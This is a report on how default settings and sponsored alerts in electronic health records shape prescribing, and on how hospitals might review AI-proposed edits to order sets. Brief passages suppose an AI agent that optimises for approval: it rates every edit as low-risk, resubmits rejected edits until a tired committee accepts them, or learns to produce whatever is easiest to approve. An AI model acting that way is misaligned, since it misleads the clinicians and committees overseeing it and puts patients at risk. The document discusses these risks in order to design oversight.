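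In less than five months, the alert appeared during 21 million patient visits. Practice Fusion told Purdue at a meeting that prescriptions were shifting toward extended-release opioids. Its own data showed that patients on these drugs were less likely to report that their pain had improved than patients on any other treatment it compared. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert because it had not had a proper legal review. The alert continued, and the material Practice Fusion supplied for the belated review did not explain the alert's commercial purpose. The alert had appeared more than 230 million times by the time the company withdrew it in spring 2019.

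The number of prescriptions the alert caused is harder to determine. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But the later prompts appeared for patients in pain, and doctors who see many such patients would probably prescribe more opioids anyway. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion would have to admit to "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" only if it broke the agreement.

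### The penalties and the remedy

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. This included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the forfeiture of $959,700, the price in its contract with Purdue. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including claims about false statements on the software's certification and about thirteen more sponsored alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind these alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one, and in some cases wrote the text. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote prescriptions after seeing alerts the companies had influenced. Apart from the Purdue deal, these remain allegations.

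Purdue pleaded guilty to its part in the scheme in November 2020. In April 2026 a court sentenced the company for this and much broader crimes in marketing opioids, with penalties of more than $5 billion, according to HHS-OIG's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026).

The agreement with Practice Fusion also required an independent organization to review and approve every sponsored alert before release. The US Attorney's office in Vermont would select that organization for a three-year term, according to Practice Fusion's parent company, Veradigm (2020). Practice Fusion also had to publish the documents behind the scheme.

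Independent approval addresses the weakness in the original review, where the seller approved its own product. But it applied only to sponsored alerts, so it works only if someone knows that an alert is sponsored. Practice Fusion did not volunteer that information. It told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and did not cooperate fully until prosecutors were ready to bring charges. One of its former sales executives later admitted to deleting hundreds of relevant files from a company laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

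Prosecutors built their account largely on emails, contracts and sales presentations. Doctors saw none of these documents, although they had seen the alert millions of times.

### Why checking individual orders isn't enough

Auditors of medical care ordinarily take a sample of patients' records and check whether each order was appropriate. This is a sensible way to find careless doctors, but it is poorly suited to finding carelessly set defaults.

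One reason is that every order carries a clinician's name. A prescription for 20 tablets looks the same whether the doctor chose that number or left the default in place. The Pennsylvania authority suggested that hospitals consider whether their software lets people distinguish what a user entered from what the system filled in. Where it doesn't, an auditor who finds too many blood tests may conclude that the doctors need training, even if a default caused the excess.

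Each order may also look reasonable. Suppose prescriptions for some drug vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 8 tablets, and an edit to the default raises the average by 2. An auditor has no reason to object to 14 tablets instead of 12 for any one patient. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold of statistical significance, someone would need roughly

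16 × 8² ÷ 2² = 256

prescriptions from before the edit and as many from after it. A doctor who writes five a month would need more than four years of prescriptions on each side. A hospital that writes 1,000 a month would have enough after about eight days. In this example no individual doctor could realistically notice the change from their own prescriptions, however attentive they were, while the hospital could find it easily if anyone counted.

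Omissions are even harder to notice. A sample of lead tests doesn't include the children who were never tested. An auditor could look for two-year-olds without a test, but would first have to suspect that tests were missing. The same applies to a warning left out of a menu, as in the Practice Fusion alert, or a line dropped from a checklist.

Even someone who counts every order needs something to compare the count with. A default's effect is the difference between the orders people placed and the orders they would have placed with another default, and nobody can observe that difference directly. At the Brigham, the researchers could estimate how many alerts were missing because the alerts had worked normally at other times. A default that has been in place since a hospital installed its software has no earlier period to compare with, and its effects may look like local custom.

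### What would change with an AI editor

An AI editor would probably prevent some of the accidents. When a pharmacy gives amiodarone a new number, an AI system could search every alert and order set for the old one, which is tedious for a person. It could test all 201 alerts after each edit, and it should easily spot that a rule about two-year-olds now includes a condition about smoking. Conventional software could do much of this too, but somebody has to write and maintain it.

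An AI editor could also keep better records than the Brigham's staff did. Ideally the hospital would have a provenance record, a log of who or what proposed, edited and approved each piece of standing content, when and why. If the software logs every edit automatically, nobody has to remember to do it. With a working provenance record, the investigators could have solved the lead case without restoring old tapes.

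But the Brigham already had an automatic log, and nobody had noticed that it was broken. Even a perfect log of edits to the amiodarone alert would have been blank, because the relevant change was to the drug's number. The record therefore has to cover both the rule and the lists and codes it depends on. The deleted files at Practice Fusion are also a reason to store the record where neither the AI system nor its vendor can alter it.

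Other problems would get worse because an AI system can propose edits much faster than a committee can. If a hospital makes dozens of edits in the same week, it may be unable to tell which one changed the orders. Frequent edits also make gradual drift easier to miss. If reviewers compare each new version only with the previous one, they may approve ten increases of one tablet when they would have rejected a single increase of ten. A vendor's AI system could also make the same mistake at many hospitals at once, so each hospital might look normal compared with the others.

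Slant could be harder to prove when an AI system sets the defaults. The system might favor a drug because a vendor instructed it to, or because its training data included a lot of promotional material. The vendor's instructions, if someone keeps them, could be as revealing as Practice Fusion's emails. A bias from training leaves no such document, and the people running the system may not know about it. In either case, the system might cite respectable guidelines to justify an edit, much as the Practice Fusion contract did.

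A provenance record can show the exact date of an edit but not what clinicians would have ordered without that edit.

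## Does a clinician's sign-off catch a bad default?

Companies that sell AI for health records usually respond to worries about mistakes by saying that a clinician must sign off. *MDwAIstScheduler* (2026) describes a device that turns a doctor's speech into draft orders, and its developers promise that "nothing reaches the record without human sign-off". But in Memphis a doctor signed every prescription for 20 tablets, so sign-off did not stop the bad default from going through.

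A sign-off can catch an order that is wrong for one patient, such as ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease or an adult dose for a child, but not a small shift across thousands of patients, such as from 12 tablets to 14. Clinicians are also unlikely to notice an option that the form never showed. Liu and colleagues, who built the Vanderbilt order-set system, observe that experts may be able to spot wrong items in a long order set but find it far harder to identify what is missing. Those experts had set aside time to review the order set, whereas a doctor signing an order has a patient waiting.

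This leaves the conspicuous mistakes, and even there a signature helps only if clinicians notice them.

### Planted errors and wrong advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study was a simulation, so the physicians might have read more carefully with real patients, or less carefully on a busy day.

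The result is less discouraging for defaults than it looks, because hundreds of people see a faulty default, while only one reads a faulty message before it goes out. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, which together with the average implies that about a third caught each one. Even if only one in a hundred uses of a faulty default led to a report, the chance of 300 uses passing without one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

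That calculation holds only if doctors report the error instead of just fixing it for their own patient. The error also has to look wrong to them. If 14 tablets seems fine to one doctor, it will probably seem fine to the next 300.

Wrong advice can also change what doctors think. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of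 each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. Every physician had the training and access to AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, or whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The senior Michigan surgeon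 may have been right that residents rely on order sets more, but senior clinicians may also follow bad defaults.

The best evidence from real patients comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 visits, partly in 42, and not at all in 48. They didn't accept all the advice they received, since they changed nothing in 62% of all visits. The advice also reduced risks already present in the clinicians' notes in 118 visits, and follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

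### Why some studies find little automation bias

Studies of pathologists give much lower figures for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy with AI help in only 32 of 5,264 readings, or 0.6%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. The researchers found strict harm from adopting a wrong suggestion in 12 cases, about a tenth of the AI's errors, which is still far less than two thirds.

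In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct estimate to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change this rate but made the resulting estimates less accurate. As in the lung study, the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

These experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably helped. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment. Clinicians nearly always see a default first, so the less favorable results are probably a better guide to whether sign-off catches a bad one.

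Deferring to the AI is also often sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with an AI's reading of an ear image switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, the AI's help corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. Clinicians who work with a system like that learn to trust it, and when it fails, they will have had little practice at doubting it.

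Doctors don't always adopt an AI's assessment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from other doctors' notes, and it did little better than chance. So the doctors weren't copying the assessments wholesale, though this test could miss a small change in what they wrote.

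### How much of a draft clinicians change

Nobody seems to have published how often clinicians edit or reject AI-drafted orders. The nearest evidence concerns notes and messages, and the highest rate of unchanged sign-off comes from a vendor, Knowtex. *KnowBench* (2026) reports that across more than a million visits, clinicians made no substantive changes to 97.99% of the content drafted by Knowtex's system before signing it.

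*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports more editing. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the amount of editing depends heavily on the doctor and partly on specialty. The vendor supplied these figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes.

Clinicians seem pickier about messages to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at one hospital started from the AI's draft in 58% of replies and kept a large part of it in 43% of those. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those. These clinicians could choose a blank reply instead, whereas a default number is already filled in.

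Planted errors, like those in Biro's simulation, can show whether a low editing rate reflects good drafts or careless reading, and so can review by someone with no other duties. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed messages that an AI had drafted after interviewing actors playing patients. They accepted 93.3% of the messages, some after editing, but only 55% of cases gave them no clinically significant reason to edit. They found about as much to change in messages that human clinicians had written.

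Carefully checking an AI draft takes up time the draft was supposed to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the AI's text across 24 reports but didn't report saving much time, because they were responsible for every line and had to verify it all. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". It gives busy clinicians a reason to skim, since they can't save that time if they check everything.

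### Why doctors dismiss alerts but keep defaults

Doctors would seem unlikely to simply accept a default, since they often override their software's alerts. They overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, according to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts and warns that overriding can become a habit.

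A high override rate for alerts is weak evidence that doctors would correct a bad default, because dismissing an alert and keeping a default are much the same behavior. A hurried doctor will do both because each is the quickest way to carry on. An alert usually arrives when the doctor has already decided what to do, and a default number stays in place unless the doctor changes it.

Prescribers needed fewer keystrokes overall after Ancker and colleagues introduced their default of 12 tablets, even at the health centers where prescribing did not clearly change. An alert adds work because the doctor must stop to read it. The doctor can also see that somebody disagrees, and may look for reasons to object. One doctor may want to repeat the blood pressure reading first, and another may think a colleague should handle it. With a prefilled 20, the doctor sees no claim to dispute.

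Some overrides do reflect judgment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how the body clears certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient already had such a painkiller on record, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient did not. They presumably reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before could take it again. That reasoning isn't always safe, but the difference suggests that doctors override the software when they have information of their own to weigh against it.

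### What pharmacists catch

Hospital pharmacists often have such information because they check what a patient was taking at home. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (2018), Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 physicians at two English hospitals. When a doctor selected a drug, the software proposed a complete order with a standard dose, and doctors sometimes accepted it by accident. One physician guessed that "easily 30–40%" of the notes pharmacists sent to doctors were about doses that differed from the standard one. A pharmacist described doctors leaving an inhaler order on the Accuhaler version because it came first alphabetically.

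For *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system* (2019), McLeod, Karampatakis and colleagues interviewed six ward pharmacists at another English hospital. One described a doctor who prescribed a twice-daily antibiotic at about 10 a.m. The software set the first dose for 10 p.m., and the doctor didn't always remember to order an immediate one. The pharmacists credited people rather than software with catching mistakes before they did serious harm. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese women's and children's hospital intercepted more than 500 prescribing errors in three months, including 76 severe ones.

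So a second person catches wrong defaults, at least when the right answer is written down somewhere else. If a patient takes 40 mg of a statin at home, a reviewer can see that a hospital order for 20 mg is wrong. When a teenager gets a first opioid prescription after a tonsillectomy, the reviewer has no home dose to compare it with.

Even a correct query may not get an order changed. Physicians in the focus groups often couldn't tell whether a colleague had chosen an unusual dose or left the default in place, and doctors covering at night tended not to change such orders. Pharmacists who correct the same default for one patient after another may also help it persist, because the people who set it don't see the harm it would have done. If the physician's guess was roughly right, the hospital needed to change its defaults more than it needed to remind its doctors.

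### Working and supervising at once

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI products make human supervision likely to fail, partly because supervising makes people worse at it. Someone using an AI agent must judge whether each of its steps is safe while also trying to get a task done. After enough requests for permission, the person stops paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". With long use, people also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake.

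They add that the damage can feed back into the AI. If developers train a system on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success, and the system may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve. Knowtex's system already learns from clinicians' corrections, and content they signed at one visit shapes the draft for the next. An error that a clinician overlooks could therefore reappear in a later draft as content that was already signed.

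This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns programmers, essay writers and people's own accounts of losing focus. Its argument about divided attention still fits a doctor signing orders very well. Approval fatigue may even understate the problem with defaults, because a default comes without the request for approval that an agent makes for a particular step.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. To the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorize. They say better explanations may help, but reading them uses attention that people are already running out of. A randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues supports their doubts about explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians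 in the study less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the claim that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, because it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

Their remedies vary in how well they suit defaults:

- With **pre-commitment**, the user records a decision before seeing the AI's. A doctor would type a number of tablets and only then see the suggested one. This attacks the problem most directly but gives up the saved keystrokes, so a hospital might reserve it for a few risky drugs. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.
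- **Canaries** are planted errors that test whether the reviewer is awake. In a live record, a missed canary could reach a patient, so a hospital would need test patients or a reliable way to stop the order.
- **Behavioral monitoring** looks for signs such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It is also workplace surveillance, and doctors who know that someone is timing them can leave the screen open for longer.
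- **Role separation** gives the checking to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output, which is roughly what a pharmacist does now.

They also recommend breaks and rotation. These would help a tired doctor notice an adult dose on a child's chart, but even a rested doctor sees only one patient's order at a time.

### Could a second AI do the checking?

An AI checker can read every order without getting tired. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a second model that hides a first model's predictions when they look unreliable, and finds that this can improve the joint result of clinician and AI. But the clinicians were simulated. Under one rule, they accepted every prediction for elderly or complicated patients and 20% of the rest.

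*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) provides some evidence from real clinics. It studied a later version of the Kenyan tool that checked clinicians' work during the visit and raised warnings automatically. In visits that triggered more warnings, clinicians who could see them spent longer and made fewer treatment errors than clinicians who couldn't. The AI model GPT-4.1 graded the errors in that analysis. The tool checked people's decisions, which is easier than checking another AI system that may share its weaknesses.

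A clinician adds less to an AI checker when both tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a clinician misses two thirds of faulty orders, as in Biro's simulation, and an AI checker misses a fifth. If their misses are unrelated, about 13% of faulty orders get through. If the clinician also misses everything the AI misses, 20% get through, and the clinician adds nothing. The result is the same if the clinician stops looking because the AI has already checked. A model that reviews a default it wrote may miss far more than a fifth of its own mistakes.

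AI systems are also susceptible to defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online grocery store. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose one of two products in six categories. Without a nudge, they picked the target product about half the time, as the design ensured. When the store preselected it, agents with reasoning turned off picked it about 92% of the time, and agents set to reason at length picked it about 86% of the time.

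Reasoning therefore weakened the default's effect, mostly in the larger models, but most of the effect remained. Reasoning slightly strengthened a different nudge. When the store labeled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. If a hospital told its AI reviewer to think harder, the reviewer might be slightly less likely to accept a number because it was already in the field, but slightly more likely to accept it because of a note that most colleagues use it.

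The shopping agents were told only to pick what they preferred for a meal with friends, so keeping the preselected tomatoes had no downside. A reviewer with a dosing guideline can check the dose against it and should be harder to sway. Still, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that other features of a page can sway agents more than people. They tested 17 models on pairs of products, varying the price, rating, order and sales messages such as "best seller". The messages shifted people's choices by about 10 percentage points, while some agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points in response to one of these features. The study did not test preselected options.

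Pre-commitment would suit an AI checker better than it suits a doctor. The software could give the checker the patient's details, have it propose a dose, and only then show it the form's default. The extra step would take little compute and require no extra typing from a doctor. This check should catch a default that is badly wrong for a patient, but not a small shift in the dose.

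## What should be checked before an AI-made change goes live?

A hospital is most likely to catch a small shift in a default before release, when a reviewer can consider every patient the edit will affect. Hospitals already have procedures for reviewing edits, because their staff have edited order sets and alerts for decades. Those procedures are meant for edits that a person wanted and took some trouble to request.

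### How hospitals review changes now

In the United States, a hospital's medical staff, nursing and pharmacy must approve its electronic and written order sets and protocols, under the Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012). They must also regularly review standing and protocol orders, which must follow evidence-based guidelines, according to the American Medical Association's *Regulatory myths standing orders* (2026). The approval requirement applies regardless of who drafted the order set, so an AI system's draft needs the same approval as a pharmacist's.

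A change usually starts with a request. In its staff instructions, *CDS Presentation*, the hospital system WakeMed asks for a form that describes the problem and what people will do about it besides changing the software. A committee of clinicians, pharmacists and IT staff then reviews the request. The University of Utah's committee also requires that the people who would receive a new alert or reminder want it, according to *A Pragmatic Guide to Establishing Clinical Decision Support Governance* (2018).

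Cleveland Clinic set up a similar group when its clinicians were seeing more than three million alerts a month. According to the clinic's *Fighting Alert Fatigue to Improve Patient Safety and Standardization of Care*, the group asks whether a safety event prompted the request, how widely the change would apply and how the requester will measure success. When one department wanted an alert for overdue tests, the group added the test to an existing checklist instead. Requesters later report data on the results, and the group keeps, changes or switches off the alert.

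The most detailed official advice on testing and release comes from the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) are eight checklists that organizations use to assess the safety of their own health records. The checklist on ordering, *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), recommends testing new content before release and again with test patients in the live system. After any change, the hospital should also retest its existing rules, which might have caught the Brigham's lead-test failure.

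A second checklist, ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), recommends a task force of clinicians, IT experts, data analysts and quality staff for changes to the record system. It also recommends naming a few senior people, such as the head of pharmacy, who can approve an urgent safety change at short notice.

### What the advice on AI adds

The new AI section in ONC's 2025 revision says hospitals should add people with AI expertise to the committees that already oversee their software, and keep an inventory of the AI systems they use. It also says anyone in the IT department should have the authority to switch off an AI system at any hour. The section lists "Wait for better evidence" as the suggested source of input for small organizations.

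ONC also recommends logging each use of an AI system, including the model version, the input, the output, the responsible clinician and the patient's ID. This log suits a draft order, but an edit to an order set has no patient to record. The ordering checklist recommends yearly testing of AI used for medication orders, but an agent could propose hundreds of edits between tests.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University, sets out a fuller process. A hospital would judge each AI tool by how severe and how likely its harms are, name the people responsible for it, and plan how to pause it. If possible, the team that oversees a tool should share no members with the team that runs it. Changes to the tool may require a new review.

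When an approved AI agent edits an order set, the agent itself hasn't changed, so even its hundredth edit could pass as normal operation. The hospital's older procedures for order sets would cover that edit, but they don't require disclosure of which model proposed it or what instructions the model had. The committee that reviews order sets should therefore see every AI-made edit, along with information about the AI system that a human requester would never have had to supply.

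### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer should start with the old and new versions side by side, with removals marked as clearly as additions. Otherwise, the reviewer could miss that an edit meant to tidy a checklist also dropped its line on blood thinners. The reviewer should also see the form as a clinician will, because moving an item can push it off the first screen, which a list of changed text may not show. To catch gradual drift, the software should compare the new version with the last one that received a full review, as well as with the previous version.

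The next thing to check is the provenance record, which guards against untraceable edits like the one to the Brigham's reminder. For an AI-made edit, it should include the model version, the instructions the model received, the documents it retrieved and any changes a person made to its draft. The record should also keep rejected proposals. Otherwise an agent could keep rewording and resubmitting the same edit until a tired committee approved it.

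Reviewers should check a model's explanation for its proposed edit, because the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the model. The model's instructions and the documents it retrieved are stronger evidence of what influenced it.

The agent should support its edit with specific passages the reviewer can open. In Vanderbilt's order-set study, the reasons printed beside the example suggestions cite no sources, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether suggestions could be traced to documents. A committee cannot check the claim that apixaban is "a well-tolerated anticoagulant", for example, without knowing where it came from. The agent should also have to cite the best evidence against its proposal, to guard against selective use of guidelines, as in the Practice Fusion opioid alert.

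Reviewers should check whether the evidence supports making an option the default or only listing it. A trial showing that a test helps some patients is a reason to list the test in an order set. Ticking it in advance requires evidence for the much stronger claim that most patients for whom the order set is used should have the test.

A proposal should then include a numerical prediction of its effect on orders. Without a prediction, almost any later result can look like success. Predicting a number also helps reviewers think about consequences. If Hershey's staff had written down that preselecting a platelet count would add hundreds of blood draws, someone might have pointed out the infection risk before release. ONC's ordering checklist doesn't include a prediction, though Cleveland Clinic's question about measuring success comes close.

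The average effect can hide risks to particular patients, such as those with a reason to avoid the NSAID preselected in San Francisco, so the record should list the groups the edit affects. ONC advises configuring orders separately for children, older adults and people with special conditions, such as pregnancy and kidney disease. A reviewer can consider whether each group should have a different default or none.

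The record should include conflicts of interest because a slanted edit can look ordinary, and a rule requiring outside approval, like Practice Fusion's, can't work if sponsorship is undeclared. For an AI-made edit, the declaration should cover the company that supplies the model, anyone who wrote its instructions and anyone who paid for the documents it searches. It should also cover the hospital's own interests, such as revenue from an edit that increases billable tests, even if no outside company is involved.

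Every edit also needs an owner, a named person who answers questions about it and responds when it goes wrong. A committee should not be the owner, because each member can assume that another is watching. Joyce and colleagues recommend reassigning responsibility when people change jobs. The owner also needs a deputy, as the forgotten flu reminder shows. The owner should not be the only approver, since people are poor judges of their own proposals.

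Finally, approval should expire, to guard against outdated defaults like Michigan's 30 opioid doses. *Compliance with standing orders protocol rule can be difficult* quotes the US government's interpretation that a yearly review of each standing order is enough, but approval of a recent or uncertain edit should expire much sooner.

The hospital must also decide what happens if the expiry date passes and nobody acts, which is itself a default. If the content disappears, doctors could lose an order set for sepsis overnight. If it stays and nothing else happens, the expiry date has no effect. For most content, the software should keep the content in use and alert the owner, then the owner's superior. For an optional preselected test, the software could untick it but leave it on the list.

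An AI system can fill in all of these entries within seconds, and well-written entries are poor evidence that anyone has thought about them. A reviewer should at least estimate the effect on orders before seeing the agent's estimate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this pre-commitment, which is far more practical for one reviewer judging one edit than for a doctor signing dozens of orders.

### Sorting changes by reach and harm

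No committee can give every edit this much attention, but for defaults, the size of an edit is a bad basis for deciding which ones to review thoroughly. Ticking a box is about the smallest edit possible, yet the platelet count at Hershey shows how large its effect can be. Rewriting forty lines in an order set that doctors open twice a month might affect almost nobody.

A better rule would rank edits by a rough product:

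uses per month × change in uptake × harm from each wrong or missing order.

Joyce and colleagues recommend judging tools by the severity and likelihood of harm, which covers much of what should be checked. But the likelihood of harm to each patient doesn't show how many patients a default will affect, and that reach is its main danger. Changes to defaults deserve extra weight, since they shifted ordering in every case that Raban and colleagues reviewed.

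Some edits, such as reordering a list, are hard to classify because their effect on uptake is uncertain. Cleveland Clinic's group says that people's first impulse is to pick from the top. The English inhaler orders fit that pattern, but the Ringer's solution edit does not. The level of review should therefore depend on the potential harm. One reviewer is probably enough if the list contains two equivalent fluids, but the edit needs a full review if it contains several strengths of morphine. The reviewer should also check whether the software highlights the first item so that pressing Enter selects it, because reordering the list would then change the default.

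A **dropped checklist item** is harder to assess, because its effect on orders may be close to zero. Suppose surgical staff use a checklist 500 times a month, and the line on blood thinners catches one patient in 200 whom they would otherwise have missed. Removing it would affect two or three patients a month, too few to notice in a count of orders, but one of them could bleed badly during surgery. Nobody is likely to know the one-in-200 figure in advance. It is safer to send every removal of a safety prompt to full review, whatever its estimated effect.

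Changing a unit from "mg" to "mcg" adds one letter and divides the dose by a thousand. Replacing an old drug code with a new one across 200 order sets is a much larger edit, but it should not change any orders. The amiodarone case shows what happens when someone forgets to replace a code. Software can test whether the orders stay the same by running the old and new versions on the same test patients. If every result matches, a person can approve the whole batch at once.

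The rule depends on accurate estimates, and an agent should not make them alone. An agent that optimizes for approval of its edits, or has merely learned that short reviews go better, could rate everything as low-risk. Much of the sorting can rely on facts that ordinary software can check: how often clinicians use the form, whether any preselected value changed, whether anything disappeared, and whether the edit involves a high-risk drug. When the expected effect is unknown, reviewers should use the high end of the plausible range.

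### A worked example: telemetry

Suppose an AI agent proposes to tick telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) by default on the admission order set that a hospital's medical residents use. The agent is invented, but the hospital is a real one from the review by Raban and colleagues. The hospital removed that default tick in about September 2017, and the share of patients with a telemetry order fell from 79.1% to 21.3%. The agent's reason for restoring it is that residents once ordered telemetry for almost four in five patients, so the tick would save them a click.

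The figure is right, but it is poor evidence of what residents wanted, because it mostly results from the item having been ticked by default. An agent could easily mistake such a figure for a preference. ONC recommends reviewing the most commonly used items in an order set to adjust its defaults, but an agent that did this with data from before the change would keep restoring whatever the hospital had once ticked. The reviewer should ask for data from a period when the item was unticked.

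The earlier change provides a good prediction. If its effect reversed, orders would rise by about 58 percentage points. Residents admitted 1,163 patients through this order set over 16 months, or about 73 a month, so ticking the box by default would add about 42 telemetry orders a month, or 500 a year. At Hershey, the rise and the later fall were almost the same size, which makes a reversal plausible. But residents who are used to deciding for themselves might untick the box more often, so a reviewer could reasonably record a range of 40 to 60 points.

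Whether those orders would help is less clear. Heart specialists recommend telemetry for a limited set of conditions, and overuse can lead to unnecessary tests and to staff ignoring alarms, according to *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*. *Assessing Telemetry Utilization in Inpatient Care* found that 476 of 822 telemetry orders (57.9%) did not meet evidence-based criteria.

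If the same share applied to this hospital's orders when the box was ticked, about 24 of the 42 extra orders a month would be unnecessary, assuming residents choosing without the tick picked patients no more accurately than before. The figure would be about 33 if those residents picked only patients who needed monitoring. That leaves 9 to 18 patients a month who should have telemetry and would gain it. These numbers are rough because the rate comes from a different study, but the agent's proposal isn't absurd, since the current default may be leaving some patients unmonitored.

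The completed record could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new content | Telemetry goes from unticked to ticked; nothing else changes |
| Provenance | Agent's model version, instructions and data sources; link to the 2017 decision to untick the box |
| Evidence | Supports telemetry for certain heart conditions, not for all admissions; the agent's ordering data come from before the 2017 change |
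| Expected effect | From about 21% of admissions to about 79%; roughly 42 more orders a month |
| Patients affected | Those without a heart condition gain unneeded monitoring; some who need it stop being missed |
| Conflicts of interest | Vendor declares no income from monitoring equipment; finance office checks whether the hospital earns more from monitored beds |
| Owner | The head of hospital medicine, by name, with a named deputy |
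| Expiry | None, since the committee rejects the edit; 90 days for any narrower version |
| Decision | Reject the tick for all patients; invite a version limited to patients with a recommended reason for monitoring |

This edit belongs near the top of the review list because of its reach and potential harm, although monitoring a patient unnecessarily is much less dangerous than giving the wrong drug. Ranking edits by size would have put it at the bottom. The 2017 decision matters most here because, without the link to it, a committee whose members had all changed since then could approve the tick as a harmless convenience.

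### Fifteen thousand suggestions

The telemetry review might take a well-prepared committee half an hour. For less than $900, Vanderbilt's experimental system could produce about ten suggestions for each of the hospital's 1,496 order sets. If a person needed three minutes to read and judge each one, which is an assumption and probably an optimistic one, the job would take

1,496 × 10 × 3 minutes ≈ 750 hours.

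That is almost 19 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed $150 an hour for a physician, it would cost about $112,000, well over a hundred times the cost of generating the suggestions.

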